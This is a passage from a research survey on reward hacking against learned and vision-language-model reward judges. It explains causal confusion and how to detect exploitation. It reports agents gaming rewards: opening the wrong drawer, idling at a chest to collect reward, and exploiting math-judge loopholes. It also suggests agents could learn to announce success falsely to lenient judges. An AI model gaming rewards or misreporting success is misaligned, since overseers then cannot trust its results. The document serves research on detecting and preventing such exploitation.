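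The comparison may have helped when the agent handled the wrong object. If the agent lifts a cup when its goal is to lift a book, a sentence about the cup should fit the frame better, which lowers $p$ for the book. But this requires a model that can tell the objects apart. Luo and colleagues tried a similar comparison with the drawers, subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction. The difference was usually higher for wrong-object failures than for successes, so the comparison made the scoring worse.

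Larger models also gave better rewards. When Baumli and colleagues enlarged the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it became more accurate on recorded attempts, and the agents it trained did better. Rocamonde and colleagues found a sharper effect when they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel. The agent never succeeded with the three smaller versions of CLIP but succeeded every time with the largest, although the accuracy of the rewards had improved only gradually with size.

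Rocamonde and colleagues' evaluation was also a mild test for exploitation. From each experiment, they picked the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward, and one of the researchers watched 100 of its attempts. The researcher would probably have noticed an agent that had learned to fool CLIP, but recorded a 100% success rate for five of the poses. They left the effect of stronger optimisation to future work.

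More recent results on judge size are mixed. Gumbsch and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family, and the agents trained with it did about as well or worse. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, built from recordings of real robots, RoboReward-8B made smaller errors than any of the much larger general models they tested, which suggests that training on relevant examples can matter more than size. GPT-5 mini also made smaller errors than GPT-5 on that benchmark.

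Lee and colleagues also found that reward models that were more accurate on recorded attempts tended to train more successful agents, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. The drawer results are compatible with this, because success rose there too, but a success rate doesn't show what the robot does in failed attempts.

### What would reconcile the findings?

Part of the disagreement comes from how exploitation is defined. Baumli and colleagues were looking for cases where the true reward drops while the learned reward keeps rising. By that standard, neither the main drawer experiment, where success rose, nor the nut experiment, where success stayed at zero, contains exploitation. Only the selector runs in which success fell would qualify.

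Baumli and colleagues report a steady gap between the learned and the true reward. They measured the learned reward during training and the true reward on separate test tasks, so the gap may exist because agents did worse on unfamiliar tasks. It could also include agents that lifted the wrong object. Separating these explanations would require sorting the failures by type, as Luo and colleagues did with the simulator's records.

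The training budget could also matter, since optimisation strengthens as training goes on, but a short run isn't necessarily safe. In the drawer runs from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had increased by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three quarters and 3.8 at the end. Success also rose at each stage, so stopping early would have meant fewer successes as well as fewer wrong-object failures.

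The scene probably explains more. Rocamonde and colleagues showed CLIP a single humanoid, so no second one could kneel in its place, and they had also improved the view. With the original textures and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The closest thing to a decoy in their experiments was ordinary standing, which looks much like standing with hands on hips. The agent's success rate for the hands-on-hips pose was only 64%.

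The reason the robot avoided the wrong object in the mixed cube arrangement may also explain Robometer's good results on the physical arm. If the objects on the table differed as clearly as a red cube and a blue one, picking up the wrong one would have scored low, and training would have made it rarer. Liang and colleagues didn't report a separate rate for wrong objects, but with 85% success it can't have been above 15%.

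A larger judge might avoid the drawer errors, because the frames show which drawer opened, but it couldn't recover depth that the frames don't show. The drawer experiments used reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a far larger frontier model would reward the wrong drawer.

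## How does a reward model trained on observations differ from the text its judge saw?

The robot that opened the wrong drawer exploited its reward model, and the image generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas" exploited its captioner. Distillation can add another weakness, even if every description is true and every label is correct, because the reward model often reads whole observations, which contain much that was missing from the descriptions the judge labeled.

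### What do the labels determine?

Write $c(o)$ for the description of an observation $o$. The judge's labels depend on the observations only through $c(o_1)$ and $c(o_2)$. If the judge compares descriptions according to some score $g$, a reward model that copies it faithfully satisfies

$$r(o) = g(c(o)) + \text{constant}$$

for every observation. Two observations with the same description would then always earn the same reward.

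Training only pushes the differences $r(o_1) - r(o_2)$ to match the labels for the recorded pairs. Adding any quantity $h(o)$ that has the same value in every recorded observation changes none of those differences, so $r + h$ fits the labels exactly as well as $r$ does. If $h$ takes other values in situations that the agent reaches later, the two reward models will score those situations differently relative to the recorded ones, and the labels give no reason to prefer either model.

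Suppose a version of Motif has a reward model that reads the whole NetHack screen, and that in the recordings the map shows an open door beside the hero exactly when the message is "The door opens." Define $h$ by adding 1 if the map shows the door and subtracting 1 if the message appears. Then $h$ is zero on every recorded screen, so the labels can't distinguish $r$ from $r + h$. But if the hero stays beside the door after the message has gone, $h$ is 1, so an agent trained on $r + h$ could earn a reward at every step by standing still. Real recordings contain many screens that show a door that opened earlier and no message. This particular confusion is therefore unlikely, but the labels can rule it out only because of those screens.

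In general, a model can learn to distinguish two features only from data in which they vary independently. Otherwise, the reward can depend on anything that accompanied the favourable text. Researchers call this causal confusion, or reward confusion when it happens in a reward model.

### Dividing a reward between two features

A small calculation shows how far the reward can drift from the text. Suppose the observation has two features. One has size 1 and corresponds to the event in the caption. The other has size 3 and is irrelevant, but the two always occur together. The judge's labels imply a score of 4 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight, so it fits the labels if

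$$1 \cdot w_1 + 3 \cdot w_2 = 4$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. The faithful choice is $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 0$, but ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 1.2$. Every update changes the weights in proportion to the features, so the second weight stays three times the first, and only this solution has that ratio. It also has the smallest sum of squared weights. With these weights, the relevant feature contributes 0.4 to the score and the irrelevant one 3.6.

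An agent that produces only the irrelevant feature gets 3.6 out of 4, or 90% of the reward. The judge would give it nothing, because the caption would mention no event. In general, an irrelevant feature $s$ times as large as the relevant one accounts for $s^2/(1+s^2)$ of the reward, which is 50% when the two are equal and 99% when the irrelevant one is ten times as large. Size here means how strongly the feature changes the network's inputs. The colour of a table can change thousands of pixels, while a latch clicking shut may change a handful.

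Testing the reward model on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because the features occur together there too. Examples of the irrelevant feature alone would reveal it, and training on them would help. If the training data include any such examples, with a score of 0, only a model that ignores the irrelevant feature can fit the data exactly. But training rarely reaches an exact fit, and it often includes a small penalty on large weights. Suppose 1% of the examples show the irrelevant feature alone, and training minimises the average squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. The irrelevant feature alone then still earns 47% of the full reward.

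Neural networks aren't linear, so these percentages don't carry over to them. The ambiguity does, because it comes from the data.

### Accurate reward models that train bad agents

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in simulated robot tasks. A program labelled pairs of attempts using the ground-truth reward, so no captioner or language model could introduce mistakes. The attempts varied widely in quality because they came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. The reward model took the robot's sensor values as input, including many that were irrelevant to the task.

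For each task, the researchers trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the ground-truth reward, then scored both agents with the learned reward. The table shows the results with 52,326 labelled pairs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward: agent trained on it | Learned reward: agent trained on ground truth | Success: agent trained on learned reward | Success: agent trained on ground truth |
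|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

The reward models ranked nearly all the held-out pairs correctly, yet in every task they scored the worse agent higher. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the reward successfully, but the reward was flawed.

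In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight for it. The trained arm spun much faster than any recorded arm, so a weight that had little effect on the recordings' scores dominated the trained arm's score.

The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded attempts had approached from the front, where moving forward always brings the spoon closer to the mouth, so the reward model had learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness. It used a relevant quantity, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but in the wrong way. Removing irrelevant sensor values improved the reaching agent almost in proportion to the number removed, but it didn't help the feeding agent.

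Increasing the labeled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to about 1% in scratching. Tien and colleagues stress that the failure persists at every dataset size, which is true, though the gain in feeding is substantial. A fifth task, in which a simulated two-legged animal runs, is a partial exception. Its reward model also scored the worse agent higher when trained on the smallest dataset, but scored the better agent higher when trained on the largest. The researchers explain that the true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as a single number.

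A larger reward model doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions, where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true function than a smaller one on the recorded situations (0.21 versus 0.23), but further from it on the situations that agents reached during training (0.71 versus 0.60).

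### Does chance decide which feature the reward model uses?

If the data fit two explanations equally well, which one the network learns may depend on its random starting weights. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents small grid worlds in which this can happen. In three of them, an agent must walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success just as well as the agent's position does. A reward model that relies on the water will reward an agent for stopping anywhere.

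Agents trained with standard preference learning earned an average true reward of 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2) over five runs in the simplest of these worlds, and 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) in a version with lava to avoid. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods mainly to how many of the five runs ended with the agent learning the wrong goal altogether. One successful run would therefore be poor evidence that the next will succeed, even with the same recordings and labels.

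In the other three worlds, the misleading arrangement appeared in 90% of training games, so the data contained some counterexamples. For example, the key that the agent had to fetch was usually yellow during training but could be any colour in the test. The researchers still found that reward models learned the wrong feature fairly often across the benchmark. In one of these three worlds, where the agent must go to a particular door, every method they tried did badly, so that result may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the reward model learning the wrong feature.

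### Can a low error guarantee a good policy?

Researchers usually accept a reward model because its error on recorded data is low. The measure that matters for the agent is regret, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. Luo and colleagues tested reward models by training robots on them because a low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation, a 2025 result they cite from Fluri and colleagues.

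Simple arithmetic shows how the two can come apart. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error over the recordings is $\delta$, and every possible execution makes up at least a fraction $p$ of them. An error of size $E$ on one execution adds at least $pE$ to the average, so no single error can exceed $\delta/p$. At worst, the reward model overrates the chosen execution by that amount and underrates the best one by the same amount, which gives

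$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\delta}{p}$$

If an execution appears once in 10,000 recordings and the average error is 0.001, the limit is 20, which is useless when rewards can't exceed 1. If an execution never appears, there is no limit. Calm water away from the goal and a spoon behind the head were rare or missing in the recordings, so even large errors about them barely affected the average. Collecting more recordings of the same kind makes the estimate of $\delta$ more precise but does not change $p$.

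### What if the reward model reads only what the judge read?

The most direct way to remove the difference is to give the reward model only the text the judge saw. Motif's reward model is formally a function of the whole NetHack observation, but Klissarov and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they feed it only the message, letter by letter. Two screens with the same message therefore get the same score, so an agent can't raise the score by arranging the map.

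In roughly 5% to 10% of the pairs, the two messages were identical, often because both were blank, and the researchers recorded these pairs as ties without asking Llama 2. These ties would have helped even a network that read the whole screen, because a tie between two different screens is evidence that their differences should not affect the reward. In the calculation above, a tie between the irrelevant feature alone and an empty observation would push $w_2$ towards zero.

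A network that reads messages still lacks any information the messages leave out. It can't distinguish a beginner's first newt from an expert's hundredth, because the judge couldn't either. It may also rely on letters or words that happened to appear in the messages the judge preferred, although a short message has far fewer such coincidences than a screen.

A reward model can copy the judge's scores perfectly and still not capture what the designer wanted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from people who saw only part of what happened. It assumes that the learning system knows exactly which part each person saw and takes this into account. Even then, the feedback determines the person's goals up to a constant only in some cases. In other realistic cases, it leaves them ambiguous.

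### What if the judge and the reward model both read images?

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) adapted Motif to environments without messages by using images for both the judge and the reward model. The judge, GPT-4 used as a vision-language model, compared pairs of images according to how interesting the agent's behaviour was, and a small image-reading network learned to reproduce its choices. They wanted the agent to explore in ways that a person would find sensible, before anyone gave it a task.

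In one of their environments, a simulated robot arm sits at a desk with a drawer, buttons, blocks and a ball. The researchers asked GPT-4 about each of 200,000 pairs twice, once with images from a camera on the right and once with images from one on the left. They kept the 139,409 pairs (69.7%) for which the two answers agreed. The reward model received only the images from the right.

At first sight, this reintroduces a mismatch, since the judge had a view that the reward model lacked. But every label they kept matches GPT-4's answer for the right-hand images alone. The left-hand camera only determined which pairs to discard. (The two answers also came from different versions of GPT-4, so the filter removed some disagreements between models as well as some between views.)

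Agents trained with the filtered labels interacted more with the drawer, which is easier to see from the left. Agents trained with unfiltered labels from the right-hand camera interacted more with the ball and the blocks. The filtered set was 30% smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of fewer labels.

Giving the reward model the same image as the judge stops it from relying on features the judge couldn't see, but it can still learn to reward features the judge saw and ignored. GPT-4 may prefer an image because the gripper is holding a block, while the reward model learns to reward a patch of colour in the middle of the desk. Sancaktar and colleagues plotted the reward over several recorded episodes and found that it peaked at sensible moments, such as when the drawer opened. They didn't test whether the peaks would remain if the scene looked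 different. Their agent, like Liu and colleagues', practises inside a learned model of the environment, which has to predict the distilled reward and can add its own errors.

Giving the reward model the same inputs as the judge doesn't correct the judge's preferences either. In a simplified version of NetHack, the agent had to find a key and open a chest, which ended the game. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained an agent on the distilled reward alone, it fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed there without opening it. Standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting, and the agent could keep collecting that reward only while the chest stayed closed. With their full method, which adds a bonus for reaching situations the agent can't yet predict, the agent opened the chest much more often.

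*RL-VLM-F* (2024) also distils a vision-language model's preferences between images, but gives the judge a description of the task. The judge compares images that the agent produces while it learns so, as in ONI, it can correct some errors during training. If the agent begins to produce an irrelevant feature without the relevant ones, its images supply the missing counterexample.

### When the reward model sees less than its judge

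The text can also include facts that the image doesn't show, if the captioner has access to a simulator. In HomeGrid, for example, the bin looked the same however the robot opened it. When the labels depend on such facts, a network that reads only images can't detect them and can only use the visible features that usually accompany them.

Tien and colleagues tested this in the feeding task. When the reward model received all the relevant information, the agent trained on it succeeded 97% of the time. (The rate in the main experiment was 60%, so the two setups evidently differ in other ways.) When they hid the food from the reward model but labelled the attempts as before, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the ground-truth reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so that information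 was necessary only for computing the reward.

### Do text-reading and pixel-reading reward models differ in practice?

No published study seems to make the obvious comparison between two reward models trained on the same labels, one that reads the text and one that reads the pixels. The closest is probably *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which compares reward models that read a short list of numbers with reward models that read images.

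In Hwang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot handles one of two cubes and should choose the larger. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour. The list of numbers included each cube's size, colour and position, so both kinds of reward model could use either size or colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the attempt with the larger cube. The table gives the results for standard preference learning on one task at a time.

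| Task | Numbers, usual colours | Images, usual colours | Numbers, swapped colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 83% | 54% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Place in a bin | 100% | 98% | 83% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 100% | 87% | 5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The image-reading model for pulling scored 5%, so it preferred the smaller cube in 95% of the pairs, although it had made no mistakes with the usual colours. The number-reading models also lost accuracy, but much less.

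The pattern fits the calculation with two features. In the list, colour and size are both a few numbers. In an image, a cube's colour fills every pixel it occupies, while judging its size means comparing two outlines that may lie at different distances from the camera. Colour is therefore probably the larger feature by far in the image.

Other differences confound the comparison, however. The number-reading models trained on 1,000 pairs of 4-step clips, the image-reading models trained on 500 pairs of 64-step clips, and different controllers produced the clips. A list that includes colour also differs from a caption such as "the robot lifts the larger cube", which leaves colour out. A reward model that read only that caption could not have relied on colour.

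Hwang and colleagues also varied the amount and kind of data. For number-reading models that learned two tasks together, ten times as many comparisons raised accuracy on the picking-up task with swapped colours from 57% to only 69%. More varied data had a larger effect on the image-reading models. When one model learned all four tasks, two with a red larger cube and two with a blue one, its accuracy with swapped colours rose from 17% to 53% for picking up and from 5% to 59% for pulling. Accuracy may have stayed well short of 100% because the model also received each task's description, so it could still have memorised a colour for each task.

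### Can a reward model correct its judge's mistakes?

Reading more than the description can also be an advantage. Suppose a captioner reports whether a door has opened and is wrong 20% of the time at random, and the judge always prefers the caption with the open door. Now compare an attempt that really opened the door with one that didn't:

- Both captions are right 64% of the time, and the label is correct.
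- Both are wrong 4% of the time, and the label is reversed.
- In the remaining 32%, the captions agree with each other, so the judge chooses neither and each attempt gets half a vote.

The successful attempt receives 64% + 16% = 80% of the votes. If a reward model is given images that show the door and learns to use that information, it fits these votes by scoring each successful attempt $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ points above the failed one. It then ranks all such pairs correctly, even though a judge that scored each attempt from its caption would be wrong about one attempt in five. A reward model given only the captions can't improve on the judge this way, because it can't distinguish a wrong caption from a right one.

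Averaging works only if the errors are random with respect to the reward model's input. If the captioner reports an open door whenever the gripper blocks the camera, the labels for those images all agree, and the reward model learns to reward a blocked view. More labels of the same kind reinforce the error. Because an agent can reproduce this kind of error, averaging removes only the errors that matter least for exploitation.

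There is little direct evidence that averaging helps in practice. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of attempts written out as text. GPT-4 tended to choose the second attempt in each pair, picking it 56% of the time and the first 43%. The researchers therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which turns a preference based only on order into a tie. This cancels a systematic error, but only because they knew that the order caused it and could reverse the order.

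When Nait El Barj and Sautory's reward model clearly preferred one attempt over another, GPT-4 had preferred the same one at least 95% of the time, but the model reproduced only slightly more than half of GPT-4's clear preferences. They argue that this caution filters out noise in the labels. Their figures can't show that, because they measure agreement with GPT-4, not whether GPT-4 was right. In a separate test of 100 attempts, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 judged only 77% correctly. The reward model helped the agent find cheese in unfamiliar places more often in seven of the settings tested, but properties of the reward other than noise filtering could explain the gain.

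Tien and colleagues' experiments are evidence against relying on label noise to average out. They simulated several kinds of unreliable labeller, including one that gave the wrong answer for about 3% of pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high, but the resulting agents did much worse than agents trained with perfect labels. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the recorded situations than the one trained on perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On the situations that agents reached during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). The noise may well have averaged out in the recorded situations while making the reward less reliable in situations that weren't recorded.

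In a related comparison, Sancaktar and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a program that read the simulator's state. Agents trained with the program's labels interacted with more objects, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in GPT-4's labels. Well over 100,000 comparisons should have averaged out much of any purely random noise, so some of GPT-4's errors were probably systematic. The test favours the program, though, because the program labelled moving objects as interesting and the researchers measured success by how often objects moved.

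## How can exploitation be detected before and during training?

Researchers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures, and then check that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task while the robot learned to pull the wrong drawer more often.

### Why do the usual checks mislead?

The AUROC is a standard measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Luo and colleagues measured a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850 for Robometer on 512 attempts by the initial policy.

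The sample contained 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that achieved little. The AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits exactly into a part for each kind of failure:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, 72/424 or about 17%. $A_W$ is the chance that a success outscores a wrong-object failure, and $A_N$ is the chance that it outscores one of the others. Robometer's values were 0.539 and 0.914:

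$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer was barely better than chance at the comparison that mattered, which was between successes and wrong-object failures. The easy failures hid this by raising the overall AUROC, which would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success. In the study that started from the second initial policy, the overall AUROC was 0.813 even though successes outscored wrong-object failures in only 37% of pairs.

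A rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation either. In the main drawer experiment, wrong-object failures went from 17% to 34% of all failures while success rose. Because the mix of failures changed, the original AUROC is also out of date. If Robometer ranked each kind of failure as well as before, its AUROC would now be about 0.78.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the reweighting rule into a check that needs no training:

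1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a suspect failure (here, a wrong-object failure) or another failure. A simulator's records can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean reward of the suspect failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

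The check took between 120 and 512 executions, while a single training run took 5,040. The table shows the five drawer studies in which the researchers compared the check's prediction with the result of training. The last column shows how many percentage points more wrong-object failures rose than they did under a ground-truth reward.

| Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for all attempts | Prediction | Extra wrong-object failures |
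|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase (made after training) | +9.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | +9.7 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | +9.2 |
| Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase (made after training) | +5.3 |
| Robometer, with a repair | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 0.0 |

Four more studies used the cube task, and the check's predictions were right in all nine. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Seven guesses made by tossing a coin would all be right less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the studies cover only two tasks and one kind of exploit, and eight of the nine used some version of Robometer.

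The check predicts whether training will make a failure more or less common, but not by how much. For example, wrong-object failures were furthest above the average with the second initial policy, yet training increased them least with that policy.

Choosing the right comparison in step 4 takes some knowledge of the policy. In the cube arrangement where the requested cube was in the lower spot, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Comparing those two numbers would have predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks, but training eliminated them. The policy chose by position, so the main alternative to a wrong stack was a correct one, and correct stacks averaged 0.73. A designer who hasn't swapped the objects to learn how the policy chooses could compare wrong stacks with both averages and investigate if the two predictions disagree.

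The comparison of means applies strictly only to weak optimisation, but researchers can roughly estimate the effects of stronger optimisation by reweighting the same scored attempts by exp(reward / β). Luo and colleagues did this for the main drawer task, choosing β to match the gain in reward that training had reached. The calculation predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. It was less accurate for some other rewards, in one case predicting a 28-point rise in success when training produced a rise of about 16.

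A more serious limit is that someone has to name the suspect failure beforehand. Nobody preparing the NetHack experiments would have listed eating a yellow mold and waiting for a monster to look like the Oracle. Watching the initial policy would not have revealed this behaviour either, because that policy couldn't survive long enough. Training can create behaviour that is absent from the initial attempts. A small sample can also miss a rare failure. One that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 of them.

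### Which flaw will the agent find first?

If a judge has several known flaws, it helps to know which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a small language model that learned to solve mathematics problems. Another language model judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no mathematics, and earlier studies had catalogued 14 kinds of such text.

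For each kind, the researchers measured how often the initial policy produced it, $\hat p$, and how often the judge accepted an example of it, the false-positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded examples is

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

In a run with 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 20% of the time is rewarded about twice per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, so the agent should exploit the less convincing pattern first.

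Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all of them. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the most frequent pattern in only two. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one (97.9%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the other (93.3%) was exploited in only one of three.

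These runs were artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data containing the patterns, which the original model hardly ever produced (19 times in 174,760 answers). In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the data. Six later runs used only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again identified the first exploit every time. Control runs without added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

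The method failed once, in a run where the researchers had blocked the pattern that originally won. The judge accepted the predicted replacement 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. Producing the pattern was therefore hardly better than answering as usual, and it didn't spread. This is the condition from the reweighting rule again. A refined score includes it, with $q_0$ as the judge's overall acceptance rate:

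$$\frac{\hat p\,(\mathrm{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

The score is positive only if the pattern earns more than the average answer. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.974.

Neither score predicts what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the agent later switched from that exploit to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. As the agent uses an exploit in more of its answers, the average reward rises toward that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common. It would therefore make sense to repeat the check on the current policy during training.

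Predicting when exploitation will begin is harder. Lyu and colleagues found that higher exposure made it begin earlier, but they kept most of the training settings fixed. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) varied these settings in 325 runs on programming problems. A policy that exploited the tests more often at the start could still take longer to exploit them in half of its attempts. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing.

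Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the timing of the exploit in a larger one. The simulator's median error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But the method requires earlier runs in which the exploit occurred and a program that detects it, so it can't predict an unknown exploit. *PoEM* (2026) previews the effect of a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. The preview is trustworthy only if those policies already cover the direction in which the new reward would push, so it could also miss a novel exploit.

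### What should researchers watch during training?

The most direct safeguard is to log a measure of the true state without using it in the reward. Gumbsch and colleagues plotted the simulator's reward beside the judge's, so they could see that their robot was collecting false rewards for the nut task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses related measures for models that read images and text, including the gap between the learned reward and an oracle, and the rate of newly rewarded failures.

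The log should count each kind of failure separately, for the reasons shown in the drawer experiment. On a physical robot, people would have to label a sample of videos. With 200 videos, the standard error on a rate near 25% is about three points. That is enough to detect a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, but not the rise of about four points in the runs from the second initial policy.

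Two quantities that are easier to log would not have revealed the exploitation. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 when the robot trained on that score, and by 0.127 when the robot trained on the repaired reward, which produced no extra wrong-object failures. The policy also moved a similar distance from its starting point with and without exploitation. The KL divergence per decision was 2.46 for Robometer and 2.33 for the ground-truth reward.

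Mapping where the agent receives rewards can reveal an exploit that nobody has identified. For each reward, the researchers would record the relevant part of the true state, such as the gripper's position and the time step. With a single camera that doesn't show depth, the rewards would spread along the line of sight instead of clustering at the target. On the nut task, many would arrive while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward confusion matrix for Crafter is a map of this kind, with actions in place of positions, but it uses an expert's recordings. A map for monitoring would need to use the current agent's attempts.

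Rescoring attempts from a camera not used in training would test for optical illusions more directly. The agent has had no incentive to fool that camera, though a trick may happen to work from both views. Scores can also fall because the new camera has a worse view, so evaluators would need to compare the drop with the drop for known successes. No published work seems to measure how reliably either a reward map or a separate camera catches exploitation.

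Luo and colleagues exposed the drawer problem by rescoring stored frames with a different drawer named in the instruction. This requires no new executions, so a designer could do it before training. A second camera would not have exposed the problem, because the original frames already showed which drawer had opened.

Watching the highest-scoring attempts also takes little effort. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts from the second initial policy and the policies trained from it, and 17% were wrong-object failures. Among the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures, so anyone who had watched those 16 videos would have seen the problem. This check complements the comparison of means because the top of the ranking matters most under strong optimisation. However, the viewer needs better information than the judge had. People who see only the same misleading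 camera angle can also be fooled, as happened with Christiano and colleagues' grasping robot in 2017.

### How many failures do judges catch?

An automatic judge could do some of this monitoring if it recognises failures reliably. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The judges received the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots.

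The researchers also selected a hard set of 284 recordings, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed about. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Failures caught, all recordings | Failures caught, hard set | Successes accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 45.5% | 90.7% |
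| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 17.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 1.5% | 98.8% |

Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything in the hard set. The best judges were much more balanced, but they were right only about 70% of the time, which is no better than always answering "failure", because 70% of the hard set are failures. The strongest models tested date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A judge errs more often on the hard set than on ordinary attempts. But the hard set may be closer to what a judge is shown late in training, when the agent has learned which failures look like successes.

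In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues trace this leniency to the agent's own text. Removing that text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%. Running the same judge again with some randomness changed 6% to 9%. An agent that writes part of its own description could therefore learn to announce success convincingly, much as one model in the ACES system learned to list skills its code didn't use. Sun and colleagues didn't train agents against the judges, so they couldn't observe this.

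A strong judge could still audit a cheaper one on a sample of attempts. At the reported prices, scoring all 51,200 attempts in a modest training run with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $4,000, while scoring 500 of them would cost about $40. The audit would miss some of the cheaper judge's errors, because even the top judges tended to fail on the same recordings.

### Does the reward survive a change of wording?

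A reward model should change its score when the instruction names a different object and keep it when only the wording changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested the second requirement on 2,390 attempts by real robots, with 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Three language models screened the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that at least one model flagged as changing the meaning.

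Their main measure is the share of attempts that receive both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different paraphrases. In the table, "synonyms" means replacing individual words, and "change of perspective" means turning a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

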